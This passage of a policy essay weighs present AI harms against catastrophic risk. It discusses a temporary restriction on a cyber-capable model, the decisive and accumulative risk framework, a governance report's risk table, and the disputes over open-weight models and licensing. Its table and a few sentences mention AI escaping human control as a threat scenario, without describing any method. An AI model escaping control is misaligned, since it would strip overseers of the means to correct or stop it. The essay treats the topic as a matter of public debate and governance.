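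The seven-month figure also gives a rough idea of how long a restriction could be useful, since other developers would have reached the same level by about November if progress stayed on trend. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had about two months' head start over other users, including small firms outside the programme.

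Later events fit parts of both views. The AI-assisted attacks in Britain from September relied on cheap open models and known weaknesses. Restricting one advanced model could not have prevented them, so they support the case for resilience. The restriction may still have prevented worse attacks, but nobody knows how many there would have been if criminals had got Mythos in April. A fairer test would compare break-ins at organisations that received the model with break-ins at similar ones that didn't.

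The 19-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June also showed the danger of depending on a single point of control. Everyone lost access, including customers who used the models for harmless work or to defend themselves. The Mythos case is much stronger evidence for a short restriction that gives defenders time to make repairs than for permanently keeping powerful AI in few hands.

### Can better categories dissolve the dispute?

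Some scholars think the choice between present harms and catastrophe rests on poor categories. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, as in a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that weaken a society until it can no longer recover from a shock.

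Deepfakes might leave citizens unable to agree on basic facts, while job losses make them poorer and angrier. A cyberattack on the power grid might then cause a collapse that a healthier society would have avoided. If this is plausible, work against fraud or false information may also reduce existential risk, and people focused on present harms need not always compete for funding with those focused on catastrophe.

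Narayanan and Kapoor say their proposed change of emphasis roughly matches this distinction, with two differences. Kasirzadeh's account gives a large role to hostile groups such as cyberattackers, whereas they worry about companies pursuing profit in ordinary ways. They also think the gradual harms are very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Accumulative risk is a good reason to build resilience. It is less useful for setting priorities, because almost any social problem might contribute to a collapse and it is hard to show which ones would.

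In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argued that people who use them mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon or how long its effects are felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A hacking agent exists and does harm today, but its worst possible effects are extreme and uncertain, so neither label fits. A biased lending program is also present technology, but a family refused a mortgage may be poorer for decades. Clearer terms would help people discover that they agree about a particular risk, but wouldn't resolve a real disagreement about whether AI could escape human control.

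A report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, tries to turn such distinctions into policy. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led a group that included researchers and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. They recommend different responses according to how urgent a risk is and how serious its consequences could be. The examples in this table are illustrations:

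| Kind of risk | Recommended response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is frequent and spreads fast | React and contain it quickly | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Effects build up slowly | Keep watching and adjust early | Fewer jobs for graduates |
| Harm could be widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release, set limits in advance and keep a way to shut the system down | AI that escapes human control |
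| Other cases | Routine oversight and regular review | Minor errors in office software |

This division of work is sensible because it matches each safeguard to the risk. Extinction has to be prevented because nobody can contain it afterwards, whereas a spam filter doesn't need to be tested for catastrophic abilities. Officials can also reclassify a risk as evidence accumulates.

The framework does not specify how much to spend on each row. Qiao and colleagues find that fraud, false information and failures of critical systems already do considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are still poorly understood. An official who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely could accept the whole table and still spend almost nothing on its third row. The report also leaves out military uses of AI, where competition between countries may be hardest to restrain.

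### What both sides accept, and where they conflict

Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as no-regret policies, and people who prioritise preventing catastrophe also support them. The two groups disagree about who should be allowed to have powerful AI and who should have the authority to forbid it.

| Policy | If AI stays controllable | If AI becomes hard to control |
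|---|---|---|
| Transparency about safety plans | Buyers can check companies' promises | Officials learn about dangers sooner |
| Incident reporting | Users can avoid known faults | Near misses give warning of worse |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal neglected faults | Staff can reveal a hidden danger |
| Outside testing | Hospitals and firms can buy with more confidence | Testers may catch a dangerous model before release |
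| Open-weight models | More competition and independent research | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Licences to train models | Fewer rivals and less freedom, for little gain | The government can stop a dangerous project |

The first four rows are less disputed than the public argument suggests. Lifland thinks Amodei's plan is too weak overall but supports its risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies. However, VandeHei and Allen report that David Sacks objects that Amodei's rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

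Agreement has not led to much action either. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, a policy that hardly anyone in this dispute opposes.

Securing benefits and guarding against catastrophe conflict most over open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to promote these models and be ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model that people have already copied. This is an argument for caution, since a government can lift a ban later, but a ban can also do lasting damage if it lets a few companies become too powerful to challenge.

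Officials could reduce the conflict by asking how much danger each release would add to what already exists, which researchers call its marginal risk. Banning a model that helped attackers no more than existing open models do would give up its benefits and prevent little harm. A model that could do what only Mythos could do in April would add much more danger, so its developer might have to give defenders several months to prepare before releasing it. Both camps could accept this test in principle, but they would still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it may forbid a release.

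The same disagreement affects licences. Narayanan and Kapoor object to limiting freedom on disputed grounds. Amodei's threshold would partly meet that objection if the government could act only after tests had found a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards, because a forecast of doom alone could not stop a project. But somebody would still have to judge which safeguards were adequate, and Lifland thinks such judgements are bound to be contested because the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He still supports giving the government the power, because he trusts it more than companies judging their own products.
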